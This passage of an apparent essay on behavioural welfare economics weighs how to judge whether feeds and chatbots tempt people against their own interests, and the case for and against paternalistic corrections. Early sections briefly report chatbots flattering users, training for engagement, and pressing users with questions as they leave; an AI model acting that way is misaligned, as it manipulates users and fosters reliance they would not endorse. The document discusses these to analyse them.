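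Stated preferences can err in the other direction. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, argue that stigma makes people understate their interest in AI companions. When they corrected for the stigma, the estimated value of a free romantic companion turned positive. Someone who says she talks to her companion too much may partly be reporting what she thinks others would say.

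Hours of use may also be the wrong measure. A chatbot can give a user disastrous encouragement about her café in two minutes, and a time limit would not help. Researchers could instead adapt the morning-and-evening choice between a drama and a clip by having people choose between a candid chatbot and a flattering one.

### Writing replies and asking questions

A feed selects from what other people have made, so removing a tempting item means replacing it with a different one. A chatbot generates its replies, so a developer can remove the flattery from an answer and keep the rest. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated warm and cold versions almost equally helpful, with a gap of 0.2 points out of 100. They enjoyed the warm versions more, so removing warmth makes the chatbot less enjoyable, but developers seem to have more room than feed designers to reduce temptation without losing much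 of value. They also have more room to increase it, because training for engagement could favour any phrase that keeps people talking, and a chatbot can keep generating replies indefinitely.

A chatbot can also ask the user what she wants. She might say she has twenty minutes, or that she is learning to write and doesn't want finished essays. Few people adjust the controls on a feed, but telling a chatbot a preference takes one sentence. The best time to ask is probably at the start, since one of the tactics De Freitas and colleagues found was pressing users with questions as they leave. Even then, earlier conversations may have shaped the answer. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time.

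### What developers say about engagement

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should not flatter people or encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. The same help might be wrong for someone who has said she wants to improve. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. It also wants Claude to respect people's choices about their own lives and not be paternalistic.

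After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight when it used feedback, and to let users choose among several default personalities. In a later account, it also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials looked good.

Anthropic's test is closer to the definition of an internality, because it depends on what the person herself would endorse. But Claude has to infer this in each conversation and could be wrong. Long-term satisfaction is easier to measure, though a developer's conclusions would depend on the measure it used. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the advantage of warmth in ratings shrank by more than half over the month, but a developer that went by people's wish for more companionship would have concluded that warmth was working.

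## Which of a person's conflicting wishes counts as her welfare

Suppose a user decides on Sunday to watch a documentary on Monday night. She watches an hour of comedy instead, and on Tuesday she says she enjoyed it. On Sunday she would have paid $0.40 to be sure of watching the documentary, and on Monday night she would have paid $0.10 to swap it for the comedy. Whether she made herself worse off depends on the standard we use to judge her welfare.

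The comedy cost her $0.40 if her welfare is judged by her advance plan. The estimates of social media overuse rely on this standard, as does the model by Kleinberg and colleagues that equates a user's welfare with system 2's preferences. If her welfare is judged by her choice in the moment, she gained $0.10, and a platform that held her to the documentary would have made her worse off.

On Tuesday she seems to favour the comedy, but when she says "I enjoyed it", she isn't comparing it with anything. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people enjoyed one kind of article more but felt better off after reading the other. A researcher would have to ask her which programme she would rather have watched, and she can only guess, because she never saw the documentary.

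Experienced happiness is how she felt from minute to minute, on Monday night and afterwards. If her mood was better during the comedy than it would have been during the documentary, the comedy was the better choice unless the documentary would have made up the difference later. This standard can overrule everything she says and does, and it is hard to apply. Bernheim writes that attempts to measure well-being directly run into serious conceptual difficulties. One practical difficulty is that people's reported satisfaction with life depends on what they are thinking about when asked, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. She may rate the same evening lower if the survey mentions sleep first.

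Advance plans also vary with when people make them. Infante and colleagues cite a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch. A user may likewise make one plan on a restful Sunday and another at the end of a long Wednesday, and someone would have to decide which plan to use as the standard.

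### Respecting the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way of judging welfare that doesn't require picking a winner. They describe each decision as a set of options, X, together with ancillary conditions, d. These are features of the situation that may affect the choice but that the analyst does not count as part of what the person gets, such as the order of a menu or the time at which she chooses. One option is unambiguously better than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available:

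x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) that offers both x and y

where C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose. Suppose the platform also offers an hour of advertisements for kitchen knives, and the user never picks it on Sunday or on Monday night when she could have either of the others. The documentary and the comedy then both rank above the advertisements, but neither ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel prove that such rankings never go round in a circle, and that no other criterion that always respects choice can rank more options.

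Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of choice as an ancillary condition, rather than a feature of the programme, because it no longer applies when someone else chooses for her. A car is still red if another person picks it, but a programme is no longer "chosen by her on Monday night" if the platform picks it. Her Sunday and Monday choices are therefore between the same two programmes, and they conflict. The Sunday choice may be the better guide because she made it at a distance from whatever causes lapses of self-control. But people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is close, and think about it too intellectually beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone cannot settle which one is the better guide.

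Leaving habit aside, participants in the 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues used the six apps for 153 minutes a day and would have planned on about 129. Under the criterion, any amount between the two is defensible. Cutting use from 153 minutes to 129 makes the user $0.22 a day better off by the standard of her plan and $0.22 worse off by the standard of the moment, so the criterion doesn't settle whether time limits helped her. It does rule out much larger cuts, such as the one the $2.50 payments caused, which left users worse off by either standard if we ignore the money.

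### What would show that autoplay impairs choice?

The ranking becomes more informative if there is a good reason to disregard some choices. Bernheim and Rangel would disregard a choice if the person misunderstood her options, for example because she wasn't paying attention, forgot something important or wrongly predicted the consequences. American visitors to Britain sometimes look the wrong way and step in front of a car, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel argued similarly about addictive drugs, citing evidence that repeated use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user encounters cues linked to the drug. They therefore treated choices made away from those cues, such as advance commitments, as the better guide to the user's welfare.

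The Netflix trial showed that autoplay affects viewers' choices, but longer viewing alone does not show that a late-night session reflects impaired choice. To test for impairment, researchers could pause the stream at random moments and ask viewers what time it was, how many episodes they had watched and when they would stop. They would then give half of the viewers the correct answers and let the other half continue without them. If the informed viewers were much more likely to stop, many of them had been watching because of a mistake. But a viewer who carries on knowing that it is a quarter past one and that she has to get up at seven has understood her options. Under these criteria, temptation alone is no reason to disregard her choice.

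Researchers could also look for something like the effect of drug cues. They could ask viewers to predict how much they would enjoy the next episode, with and without a countdown on the screen, and compare the predictions with their ratings after watching. If the countdown raised the predictions but not the ratings, it would be distorting the predictions.

Testing what viewers know would be less convincing. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden discusses an experiment in which Bernheim and colleagues asked participants to value the same investment twice, once described by its final payout and once by its rate of return. If a participant did not understand compound interest, the researchers treated the valuation she gave when shown the payout as correct. Sugden objects that people may not value investments by working out cash flows, so a gap in their mathematics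 doesn't show which valuation was mistaken. Similarly, a viewer may not know what time it is because she doesn't care.

Bernheim and Rangel do not count hunger as an ancillary condition, because it changes how good a meal is for the person eating it. Tiredness may likewise change how good a comedy is for the person watching it. A researcher could ask the user on Sunday what she would want to watch on Monday if she were exhausted. If she says comedy, her two choices never conflicted, and there was no internality.

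Plans have to pass the same tests. If she predicts every Sunday that she will love a documentary but is bored whenever she watches one, her plan is based on a bad forecast.

When neither choice is impaired, Bernheim and Rangel consider counting only decisions that settle everything at once and can't be revised. They prove that under this rule, the earliest plan determines what is best in a standard model of spending over time. The result holds partly because nobody can choose her own past, so her choices provide no evidence of how she would weigh it later. What the user says on Tuesday could provide that evidence, but only if we accept her words as well as her choices.

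### Is there a rational self underneath?

Many behavioural economists assume that people have consistent underlying preferences but fail to act on them because of errors. Infante and colleagues call the imagined owner of these preferences an inner rational agent, and argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe in one. In their example, Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but perfect information, attention and self-control. If careful reasoning doesn't determine whether cake or fruit is better, SuperReasoner makes no mistake by taking whichever is at the front. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference to discover. The same may be true of a user who watches whichever of two good videos comes first in her feed.

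Identifying the inner agent with system 2 doesn't help much. Infante and colleagues point out that automatic thinking evolved first and must once have guided action by itself. Reflective thinking may have developed to support it. If so, there is no obvious reason to expect system 2 to have complete and consistent preferences of its own.

Their criticism damages claims about framing more than claims about self-control. They accept that a two-system model may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Sugden also allows that someone whose self-control fails may have a preference at the moment she acts against it. This describes a user who swears at herself as she starts another episode, but not one who planned to watch a documentary and never thought of it again.

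Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers criticisms of the field and argues that Sugden's own approach has limitations. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021), Thoma considers the criticism powerful against most earlier attempts but thinks Bernheim and Rangel's approach survives it. Sugden partly agrees, since their basic ranking uses only actual choices. He objects to their next step, disregarding some choices as impaired, because it relies on what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Thoma suggests starting such reasoning from the person's current interests, but Sugden replies that her sense of what matters to her may be just as changeable as her choice of snack.

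Another reply relies on people's demand for commitment. Some participants in the 2020 experiment gave up money to keep their time limits. That was an actual choice, so no one has to imagine an inner rational agent. But people make this choice in advance, just like the plan it protects, so Bernheim and Rangel see no neutral reason to let it overrule what people choose in the moment. If the researchers had offered at eleven at night to remove the limits for a fee, some of the same participants might have paid for that too.

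### Valuing opportunity instead

Sugden (2010), in *Opportunity as Mutual Advantage*, proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people rather than by welfare or happiness. His example is a 30-year-old choosing a pension, who has good reason to want a larger one without knowing whether the money will go on a cruise, care or a home for stray dogs. A user has a similar reason to want a service with plenty of documentaries and comedies, whichever she ends up watching. Sugden treats people as responsible agents, not rational ones, so a user's plan to watch a documentary and her later choice of a comedy both count as her own.

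By this standard, no internality exists. A user who watches comedy loses nothing if the documentary was available all along, but she does lose something if the platform makes documentaries almost impossible to find or gives her no way to turn off autoplay.

Time limits are awkward for this approach, because people who set them are choosing to have fewer options later. We could count being able to set a limit as an extra opportunity in the morning, but the limit takes one away at night, and the principle that more opportunity is better doesn't determine which matters more. *Taking psychology seriously*, a reply to Sugden, argues that people need certain capabilities as well as opportunity to have a sense of control over their actions. Someone who keeps watching after she has decided to stop has the opportunity to turn off the television but may lack the capability.

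### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to watch comedy, from second-order desires about which first-order desires to have. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes he didn't. Brown (2026) uses this distinction in *Recommended Selves* to argue that recommender systems can prevent people from being their authentic selves, because they respond to behaviour and miss the desires people endorse on reflection.

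On this view, whether a person endorses the desire behind a choice matters more than when she made the choice. The user may have planned half-heartedly to watch the documentary, and may be entirely happy to be someone who watches comedy on Mondays. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but really wants to paint. Every working day she carries out a long-term plan that she does not endorse.

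Engagement data can't reveal such desires. Brown imagines skipping one video and then watching another for twelve seconds. The recommender system records the same twelve seconds whether he wants more videos like it, thinks it was a waste of time, hates it, or stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him.

Brown takes the 2020 experiment as evidence that people use apps against their second-order desires. This is probably true of many participants, but some may have set limits because a partner had complained. A survey could ask participants whether they would get rid of the desire to scroll if they could, but the question might create the attitude it was meant to measure. Brown accepts that people partly construct such desires, and suggests that the lawyer's frustration might begin only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in that job.

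*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences of any kind contain too little information. A ranking of documentary over comedy doesn't include the reason for it, which might be curiosity, guilt or a wish to impress someone. They also argue that economists who exclude choices made under certain conditions need an outside judgement about which conditions those are. They want AI systems and institutions to use richer descriptions of what people value and why. If a user wants documentaries because she likes talking about them with her father, a comedy they both love might do just as well.

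Knowing her reasons would help a platform find good substitutes, but it would not produce an estimate in dollars or minutes. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical. They also want to separate values such as love and responsibility from "other signals", in which they include tastes as well as addictions. This seems too strict for judging an evening's viewing, since a taste for comedy may be the best reason to watch a comedy.

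### Plans that do not deserve to win

A person's long-run plans can be a poor guide to her welfare. Suppose a man plans to watch subtitled films because his friends do. Every week he gives up after ten minutes, watches football instead and goes to bed happy. A study that compared his plans with his behaviour would record a strong temptation to watch football. Researchers could check this interpretation by asking him to plan again after promising that nobody would find out what he watched. If he then planned to watch football, his earlier plans were mostly about his reputation.

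A plan made out of anxiety can be mistaken in a different way. A student afraid of failing an exam might resolve to watch nothing for a month, then watch half an hour each night because it calms her. By the standard of her plan, she overuses the app by about 15 hours. If the half-hour helps her sleep and does not affect her marks, the plan was based on a false forecast, and enforcing it would harm her.

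Socially imposed plans are the hardest to detect. Suppose a young woman avoids comedy because her parents consider it shameful. She may accurately predict how much she would enjoy it and how it would affect her week, so her plan would pass the tests for impaired choice. Frankfurt's standard would identify the problem if she resented the rule, but not if she had come to endorse it.

Experiments with time limits count all such plans as evidence of temptation. Nobody has measured what share of the reduction in use these plans account for, but if it were a third, the estimate of $1.09 per hour would fall to about $0.73.

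A plan has a much stronger claim to count as the user's welfare when breaking it leaves her worse off later. If she stays up until two on Monday night, she will be tired on Tuesday, and her Sunday plan took both days into account. If she agrees on Tuesday that she would rather have slept, she is endorsing the plan after feeling the effects of breaking it. If she planned to watch a documentary but chooses a comedy of the same length, there is no such later harm, so the main reason to favour the plan is that it came first.

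### When the feed has shaped the plan

Recommender systems can also change what people plan to watch. Suppose the user's feed shows her mostly comedy for a year, and by the end she no longer wants documentaries even on Sundays. Her plans now match her behaviour, so the measured internality falls from $0.40 to zero, although she watches the same things as before. A platform could appear to have solved her self-control problem by changing her plans.

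Edelman and colleagues distinguish changes in values that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by manipulation or outside pressure. The distinction is useful because influence from a feed is not always bad. Brown cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. It would be strange to judge her welfare by her earlier view of herself.

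But people can endorse a change for bad reasons. In another of Brown's examples, a progressive Muslim woman called Farah sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, so she spends less time with her conservative relatives. The system may have shown her those posts only because of the neighbourhood she lives in. A platform that wanted to know whether she really endorsed the change would first have to tell her why she had seen them.

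Researchers could measure how much a feed shapes people's plans by randomly assigning similar people to different feeds for several months and then asking them all to plan an evening from the same list. If the plans differed a lot between groups, estimates based on plans would depend heavily on which feed people had been using. The experiment would not reveal anyone's unshaped preferences, because nobody has any. Even a taste for documentaries comes from somewhere, perhaps from a parent or teacher.

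### Which estimates survive

| Standard | Comedy instead of the documentary | The 2020 estimate of temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Advance plan | Cost her $0.40 | $1.09 per hour |
| Choice in the moment | Gained her $0.10 | Zero, and the limits cost her $0.22 a day |
| Later judgement | Depends on which she would rather have watched | Not yet measured in money |
| Experienced happiness | Depends on her mood that night and afterwards | Not yet measured in money |
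| Bernheim and Rangel, keeping both choices | Neither is better | Limits change her welfare by between −$0.22 and +$0.22 a day |
| Second-order desires | Depends on which desire she endorses | Some unknown part of $1.09 |
| Opportunity | No cost | None |

Bao's estimate for short dramas also depends on taking a person's advance plan as the standard for her welfare, as does Carrera and colleagues' estimate for gym visits. If the standard is her choice in the moment, neither estimate measures an internality.

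Part of the soda estimate is different, because it reflects poor knowledge of nutrition as well as weak self-control. Someone who doesn't know how much sugar a drink contains has misunderstood her options, so the part due to ignorance could still count under Bernheim and Rangel's criteria. The part due to weak self-control could count only if researchers showed that something had impaired people's choices.

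Deactivation studies come closest to measuring experienced happiness, but they don't isolate the excess use. The best evidence of later judgement is the regret that Ahmed and colleagues recorded after social media sessions. To estimate the excess use from regret, researchers could ask participants each morning how many minutes of the previous night's use they regret, and compare the average with the 24 minutes that time limits removed.

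## Paternalism: objections and replies

Steering people's choices for their own good without their consent is paternalism, and it needs its own justification even when the internality is real. Suppose researchers have shown that a platform's users stay up later than they want to, and that a duller feed after 11 p.m. would help. That doesn't entitle anyone to impose the duller feed on them, just as knowing that a friend drinks too much doesn't entitle someone to water down his wine.

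### Means, ends and consent

A paternalist may correct a person's means or her ends. A platform corrects a user's means if it shows her a duller feed at eleven because she wants to be asleep by midnight and keeps failing. It corrects her ends if she is happy to watch gossip until two, but it shows her lectures because its staff consider gossip a waste of time. An internality estimate can support only corrections of means, because it measures how far a person falls short of what she herself wants. Cato Unbound's *The Rise of the New Paternalism* contrasts an old paternalism, which tried to make people conform to religious or moral ideals, with a new one that tries to make them better off by their own standards.

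How paternalistic a change is depends partly on whether the user consented to it. A platform can change a user's feed at her request, make the change a default that she can reverse, or impose it. A requested change is hardly paternalistic. Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, argues that tools for self-control should not be called paternalism, because they add to people's options.

*Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) is the best-known defence of defaults. The title refers to steering people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. The main example is American employers who enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. In one study, this raised initial enrolment from 49 to 86 per cent.

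Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, defend asymmetric paternalism, which favours policies that help people who make mistakes while doing little or no harm to everyone else. A reminder that users can dismiss with one tap could meet both conditions. A setting that they can switch off only by writing to customer service leaves them a choice, but it inconveniences people who never needed help by too much.

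Philosophers often use a stricter standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines "soft paternalism" as the view that a state may interfere only to find out whether someone is acting voluntarily and knows what she is doing. By analogy, a platform could interrupt a viewer at one in the morning to tell her the time, but it would have to let her continue if she wanted to.

### Can anyone know enough?

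Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, argue that a correction can be expected to help only if the corrector knows what people want, how far they fall short of it, what they already do about the shortfall and how they will react to the correction. This knowledge is scattered among individuals, who couldn't put much of it into words, and it changes with their circumstances. Rizzo and Whitman conclude that nobody is entitled to presume that a correction will make people better off.

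People's own methods of self-control are easy to misread. Some people eat dessert only on special occasions, and some gamblers leave their bank cards at home. A user who watches videos for four hours on Saturday may have lost control, or she may be enjoying the reward she promised herself for a week without videos.

Errors can also offset each other. Rizzo and Whitman point out that a smoker who cares too little about the future may still smoke less than she would if she were fully rational, because she exaggerates the risks. Similarly, a user may find videos too tempting but also overestimate what screens do to her brain. Removing only the temptation could leave her watching less than is good for her by her own standards.

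People may also relax their own efforts once someone else helps. In one experiment that Rizzo and Whitman describe, students could take a test of their night-time abilities, sometimes at one in the morning. Unpaid students overcame the inconvenience by persuading themselves that the test was important, while those offered $20 did not. Similarly, a user who charges her phone in the kitchen might bring it back to the bedroom once the recommender makes her feed duller at eleven. Rizzo and Whitman add that self-control weakens when people don't use it, although psychologists have since had trouble replicating much of the research on self-control as a limited resource.

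Researchers can test many of these worries. The 2020 experiment with time limits took place on people's own phones, so it measured the overuse that remained after their own efforts to control it. If outside help had quickly weakened self-control, use should have rebounded when the payments for cutting down ended. Instead, use stayed 19 minutes a day below the control group's. A correction that lasted for years might have a different effect, which a platform could check by withdrawing it from a random group of users.

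A corrector can also manage with less knowledge than Rizzo and Whitman suggest, provided the correction is small. Suppose that a share s of users has a temptation of γ per hour, the rest have none, and everyone cuts use by r hours a day for each dollar on the hourly price. If users get their payments back, a price of t changes average daily welfare by

r(sγt − t²/2)

which is a gain whenever t is below 2sγ. If one user in five has a γ of $2, any price below $0.80 does more good than harm, and nobody has to know which users are tempted. Rizzo and Whitman object that the people who need help may respond least. If tempted users responded half as strongly as the others, the limit would fall to about $0.44. The corrector would therefore need a rough idea of how responses vary, but not a file on every user.

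Rizzo and Whitman reply in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* (2021) that findings about particular people in particular circumstances don't generalise to a varied population. This is a good reason to test a correction on the feed and users it is meant for. In their earlier paper, they also predict that officials who tax potato chips will be satisfied if people eat fewer, without asking what those people lost. A platform could make the same mistake by treating any fall in screen time as a success.

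### A corrector with something to gain

Glaeser questions the motives and judgement of the officials who would correct people's choices. People have more reason to get their own choices right than an official does. Misleading a few officials also costs a company less than misleading millions of customers. Letting officials decide may therefore replace people's errors with worse ones.

A platform that sells advertising has a more direct conflict of interest, because it earns more when people stay longer. It might correct feeds at three in the morning, if advertisers pay little for that hour, but not in the evening. It might also demote links to rival sites and tell users that this protects them from distraction.

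In a post quoted on the law blog Volokh Conspiracy, Sunstein replies that the risk of official error is a strong reason to respect freedom of choice, because people can then reject a bad default. But on a platform where only one or two per cent of users ever adjust a control, that freedom gives little protection against a self-serving default.

A more convincing reply is that a platform with bad motives will still rank posts even if it isn't allowed to correct for users' mistakes. Glaeser's own reasoning suggests that people's choices on a feed will be unusually poor, because he expects more errors when sellers have strong incentives to persuade and can do so cheaply, and when customers have little reason to find out the truth. Platforms can re-rank posts at almost no cost, and people don't research a short video before watching it. The motive objection is therefore a reason to have outsiders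 check a platform's corrections, but not a reason to prefer engagement ranking.

Glaeser also suggests limiting paternalism to cases with strong evidence of self-harm, staying close to existing policies and experimenting on a small scale. Platforms can easily follow the last suggestion, because they already test most changes on a small share of users.

### Help that bypasses judgement

According to the autonomy objection, people are entitled to run their lives by their own judgement, so covert re-ranking wrongs a user even if she sleeps better, because it changes what she does without giving her a reason that she could weigh and reject. Nudges steer people by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any of them. Gingerich (2015), in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, quotes the philosophers Hausman and Welch, who warn that nudges "may threaten the individual's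 control over her own choosing". Gingerich also discusses the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's complaint that nudges contain an "element of insult". A user might well feel insulted to learn that a platform had decided not to reason with her.

One reply is that engagement ranking also bypasses judgement, so removing engagement bait may give users back some control. Sunstein (2024) compares helpful design to a GPS, which makes it easier for people to get where they want to go. But a driver using a GPS chooses her destination, sees the directions and can ignore them. The comparison would not fit a device that secretly kept overweight drivers away from bakeries, even if it lengthened their lives.

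The comparison therefore supports open corrections but not covert ones, and secrecy is seldom necessary. A video that isn't on the screen can't tempt the user, even if she knows why it is missing. Participants in the 2020 experiment knew about their time limits, having set them themselves, and the limits still worked. If a correction worked only while users were unaware of it, this would suggest many of them would reject it.

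Brown describes an account in which manipulation is hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to serve the manipulator's ends. By this definition, a covert correction made purely for the user's sake is not manipulation. But the user cannot tell the two apart, because both look like an ordinary feed.

### Users who never had a problem

In the 2020 experiment, more than a fifth of participants overused the apps by less than ten minutes a day. A correction for overuse takes away something these people enjoy and gives them almost nothing in return. This seems unfair, since watching a comedy at midnight normally harms nobody else, and they have no duty to give it up just because other people can't stop.

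O'Donoghue and Rabin defend small taxes by arguing that self-controlled people, who choose which purchases to drop, give up only those that were barely worth making. This argument is weaker for feeds because the platform chooses which videos to demote, and it may demote the ones a user likes most.

The burden on untempted users can be large. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, suggested breaks raised a strongly tempted user's utility by about 0.3 and lowered an untempted user's by about 1.1. If all users were of these two types and counted equally, imposing breaks on everyone would do more good than harm only if at least 78 per cent of users were strongly tempted. An option to switch the breaks off protects only those who use it. If half of the untempted users did so without losing any utility, the figure would still be about 64 per cent.

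Warnings also impose a burden. Glaeser, following Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, compares them to a tax that raises no revenue, because people who continue the activity enjoy it less. A message saying that most viewers regret staying up might help one person go to bed but spoil the evening of another who keeps watching.

### From correcting time to correcting opinions

The creep objection is that once people accept that a platform may override their clicks for their own good, it will find more to correct. It might begin with bedtimes, then move on to junk news, and then to political opinions that its staff consider harmful. Glaeser sees a similar pattern in the history of smoking. After the American government reported on the dangers of smoking in 1964, Congress required health warnings on cigarettes. As attitudes hardened, legislatures and courts increasingly taxed, fined and restricted smoking.

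Sunstein's own writing is another example. In the Volokh Conspiracy post, he wrote that libertarian paternalists would disapprove of New York's ban on trans fats in restaurants. In a later newsletter, *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he mentioned the harm from trans fats and said that supporters of nudges might accept bans if the evidence were very strong.

Neither example shows that the later step was wrong. People may have accepted stricter rules because they learned more about the harm. Glaeser also worries that officials who become good at persuasion will use that skill for other purposes. He notes that the US Department of Education used part of its budget for publicizing a schools law to pay a columnist who regularly praised the president's commitment to education.

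The same step would be easy to take on a feed. A simplified ranking formula that Brown reproduces subtracts ten times the probability that a post is clickbait and seven times the probability that it is low-quality news. The clickbait penalty mainly spares users headlines that would disappoint them. The penalty for low-quality news requires someone to judge which news is bad, but an engineer can add it just as easily, as one more term in the formula.

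The internality argument covers only behavior that people plan, because its estimates rely on those plans. Most people plan when to go to bed, but few plan which political party to agree with. Evidence that a user watches for too long therefore doesn't justify changing her opinions, which would need a different argument. This answers the logical part of the objection, but the practical part remains because the same staff could use the same software to change opinions.

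### Is any feed neutral?

Defenders of corrections often reply to all these objections that every feed steers people. Thaler and Sunstein imagine a cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food affects what customers eat. She can arrange the food to make them as well off as possible, arrange it at random, or try to make them as fat as possible. She has to put the food somewhere, and few people would recommend the last two options.

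Every feed has to put posts in some order. A chronological feed favours people who post often, especially just before the user opens the app. Ekstrand and Willemsen argue that every recommender system contains someone's values, and that designers should ask whose they are and whether anyone has stated them openly.

This reply shows that a platform cannot defend engagement ranking as a way of leaving people alone. It also shows that influencing users is not enough to make a correction objectionable, because the uncorrected feed influences them too.

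The need to arrange a cafeteria line somehow does not justify any particular way of steering customers. If it justified the healthy line, it would also justify the fattening one. The director also has other options, such as asking customers what they want.

Deliberately using someone's weakness is also different from influencing her in ways that can't be avoided. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes Hausman and Welch, who see something paternalistic in policies designed to exploit "people's psychological foibles for their own benefit". A shop has to put its sweets somewhere, and wherever they go will influence customers. But a shopkeeper who moves them when a particular customer walks in is deliberately using her weakness, and personalised feeds make this kind of targeting easy.

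Thaler and Sunstein agree that planners need a way to choose among arrangements. For planners who can't measure welfare directly, Thaler and Sunstein suggest picking what most people would choose if asked, requiring everyone to choose, or picking the default that the fewest people reject. Counting rejections would be misleading on a feed. If 98 per cent of users kept whichever default they were given, a late-night correction or the ordinary feed, both would seem to have overwhelming support.

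### A visible tax and an unseen change

A soda tax has a published rate. A shopper who wants the drink can still buy it for a little more, overruling the people who thought she should drink less.

A user has no similar way to overrule a changed feed. X's system narrows a few thousand candidate posts to 35, so moving a post from 30th place to 60th effectively removes it. The user might find it by searching, but only if she knows it exists. Thaler and Sunstein would let a cafeteria put its desserts in a separate place, provided customers could find them easily, but a demoted post is hard to find.

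Glaeser thinks that taxes and bans are easier to control than persuasion because voters can see a tax rate and set a limit on it, but can't easily measure the tone of a campaign. Ranking formulas fall somewhere in between. A platform can publish its weights, as X has, but if it published a weight of −20 for "predicted regret", users still wouldn't know which videos its model predicted they would regret.

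A platform could make a correction more like a tax by telling the user it had held back twelve videos tonight and letting her open the list. Like a small tax, the extra tap would discourage her from watching the videos without preventing her from doing so. She would see what she had missed, and outsiders could ask users to share their lists and check whether the platform was removing what it said it was.

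### Four tests and three cases

A correction would avoid most of these problems if it met four conditions. The platform should tell users what it changes, when and why. Users should be able to opt out easily without losing the rest of the service. The platform should have evidence that they consent. And it should use the correction, and the data behind it, only for the stated purpose.

Consent is the hardest of these to establish. Sunstein (2024) discusses judging nudges by whether they make people better off "as judged by themselves", and asks whether this means their judgement before or after the nudge. People may come to like a result only because the nudge changed their preferences. A platform could ask users to choose between their old feed and a corrected one, with neither preselected, let them try each for a month and ask again. If 60 per cent chose the corrected feed beforehand and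 65 per cent afterwards, that would be good evidence of consent. If support rose from 20 to 80 per cent, users might have learned something or the feed might have changed their tastes. The platform could then return them to the old feed for a month and ask a third time.

An easy exit can also defeat the purpose of a correction. A user who can restore her old feed with one tap at one in the morning may give in to temptation. If she asked for the correction and agreed to a delay, the platform can reasonably make her wait until the next day to undo it. If the correction is a default, she never agreed to wait, so the exit should work immediately.

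A correction to late-night feeds could pass the tests. A user might ask in the morning for fewer cliffhangers after eleven, with the setting locked until the next day. The platform could also make this the default, with a notice on the first night and a permanent off switch. A nurse who finishes work at midnight could keep the feed she enjoys. Without an off switch, the platform would be changing her feed because other people have to get up at seven. The platform would also need evidence that the correction worked, since the sleep reminders on the Chinese platform increased late-night use.

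Gambling can do much more damage than a late night, so the case for intervening is stronger. But suppose 2 per cent of users are prone to problem gambling, and a detection model identifies 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of everyone else. Of every 1,000 users, it flags 16 correctly and 49 wrongly, so about three quarters of the people it flags don't have the problem. Some of those who do may be watching poker videos as a substitute for playing, and hiding the videos could lead them to gamble again.

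A platform would do better to let any user block betting content, with a delay before she can unblock it. It could also hide betting promotions by default and let people who want them switch them on. This would be a minor inconvenience to other users and wouldn't require the platform to label anyone a gambler. If it did keep such labels, the limit on their use would be essential, because a betting company would pay well for them. Brown cites a leaked Facebook strategy document that described how the company could work out when young people felt "stressed" or "defeated".

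Political news is the hardest case. A platform can grant a user's request for no politics after dinner, since she is managing her own time. A default that demotes tempting political posts is much harder to defend, even if it applies the same rule to every party. Suppose two parties each have 100 posts that could appear in her feed, and the rule removes 30 from the first and 10 from the second because the first party's posts are more tempting. The first party's share of the eligible posts falls from 50 to 44 per cent. After a year, she might approve of the change partly because she had heard less from that party, so her approval would be poor evidence of consent. To protect her sleep, the platform could instead suggest a break from the whole feed, without choosing which politics she sees.

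## Who should make the correction: users, platforms or the law

Users can set limits for themselves, platforms can change their feeds, and governments can tax platforms, regulate them or make them pay damages. Internality estimates support the mildest of these measures most strongly, because most of the evidence comes from adults who chose their own limits. The arguments for taxes and age limits rely much more on externalities.

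### Time limits that lift after a wait

A time limit has to withstand temptation but allow for unexpected needs. A user who can lift her limit at once may do so every night. If she can't lift it at all, she may miss her sister's message about a hospital visit and abandon limits altogether. Allcott and colleagues call this the trade-off between commitment and flexibility, and they are studying it with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer.

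Their data come from the 2020 experiment, in which they randomly assigned people to different versions of the limits. Some participants could extend a limit immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. In the two-minute version, someone who had used up her 30 minutes on Instagram saw a message offering more time. If she accepted, she had to wait two minutes before she could continue.

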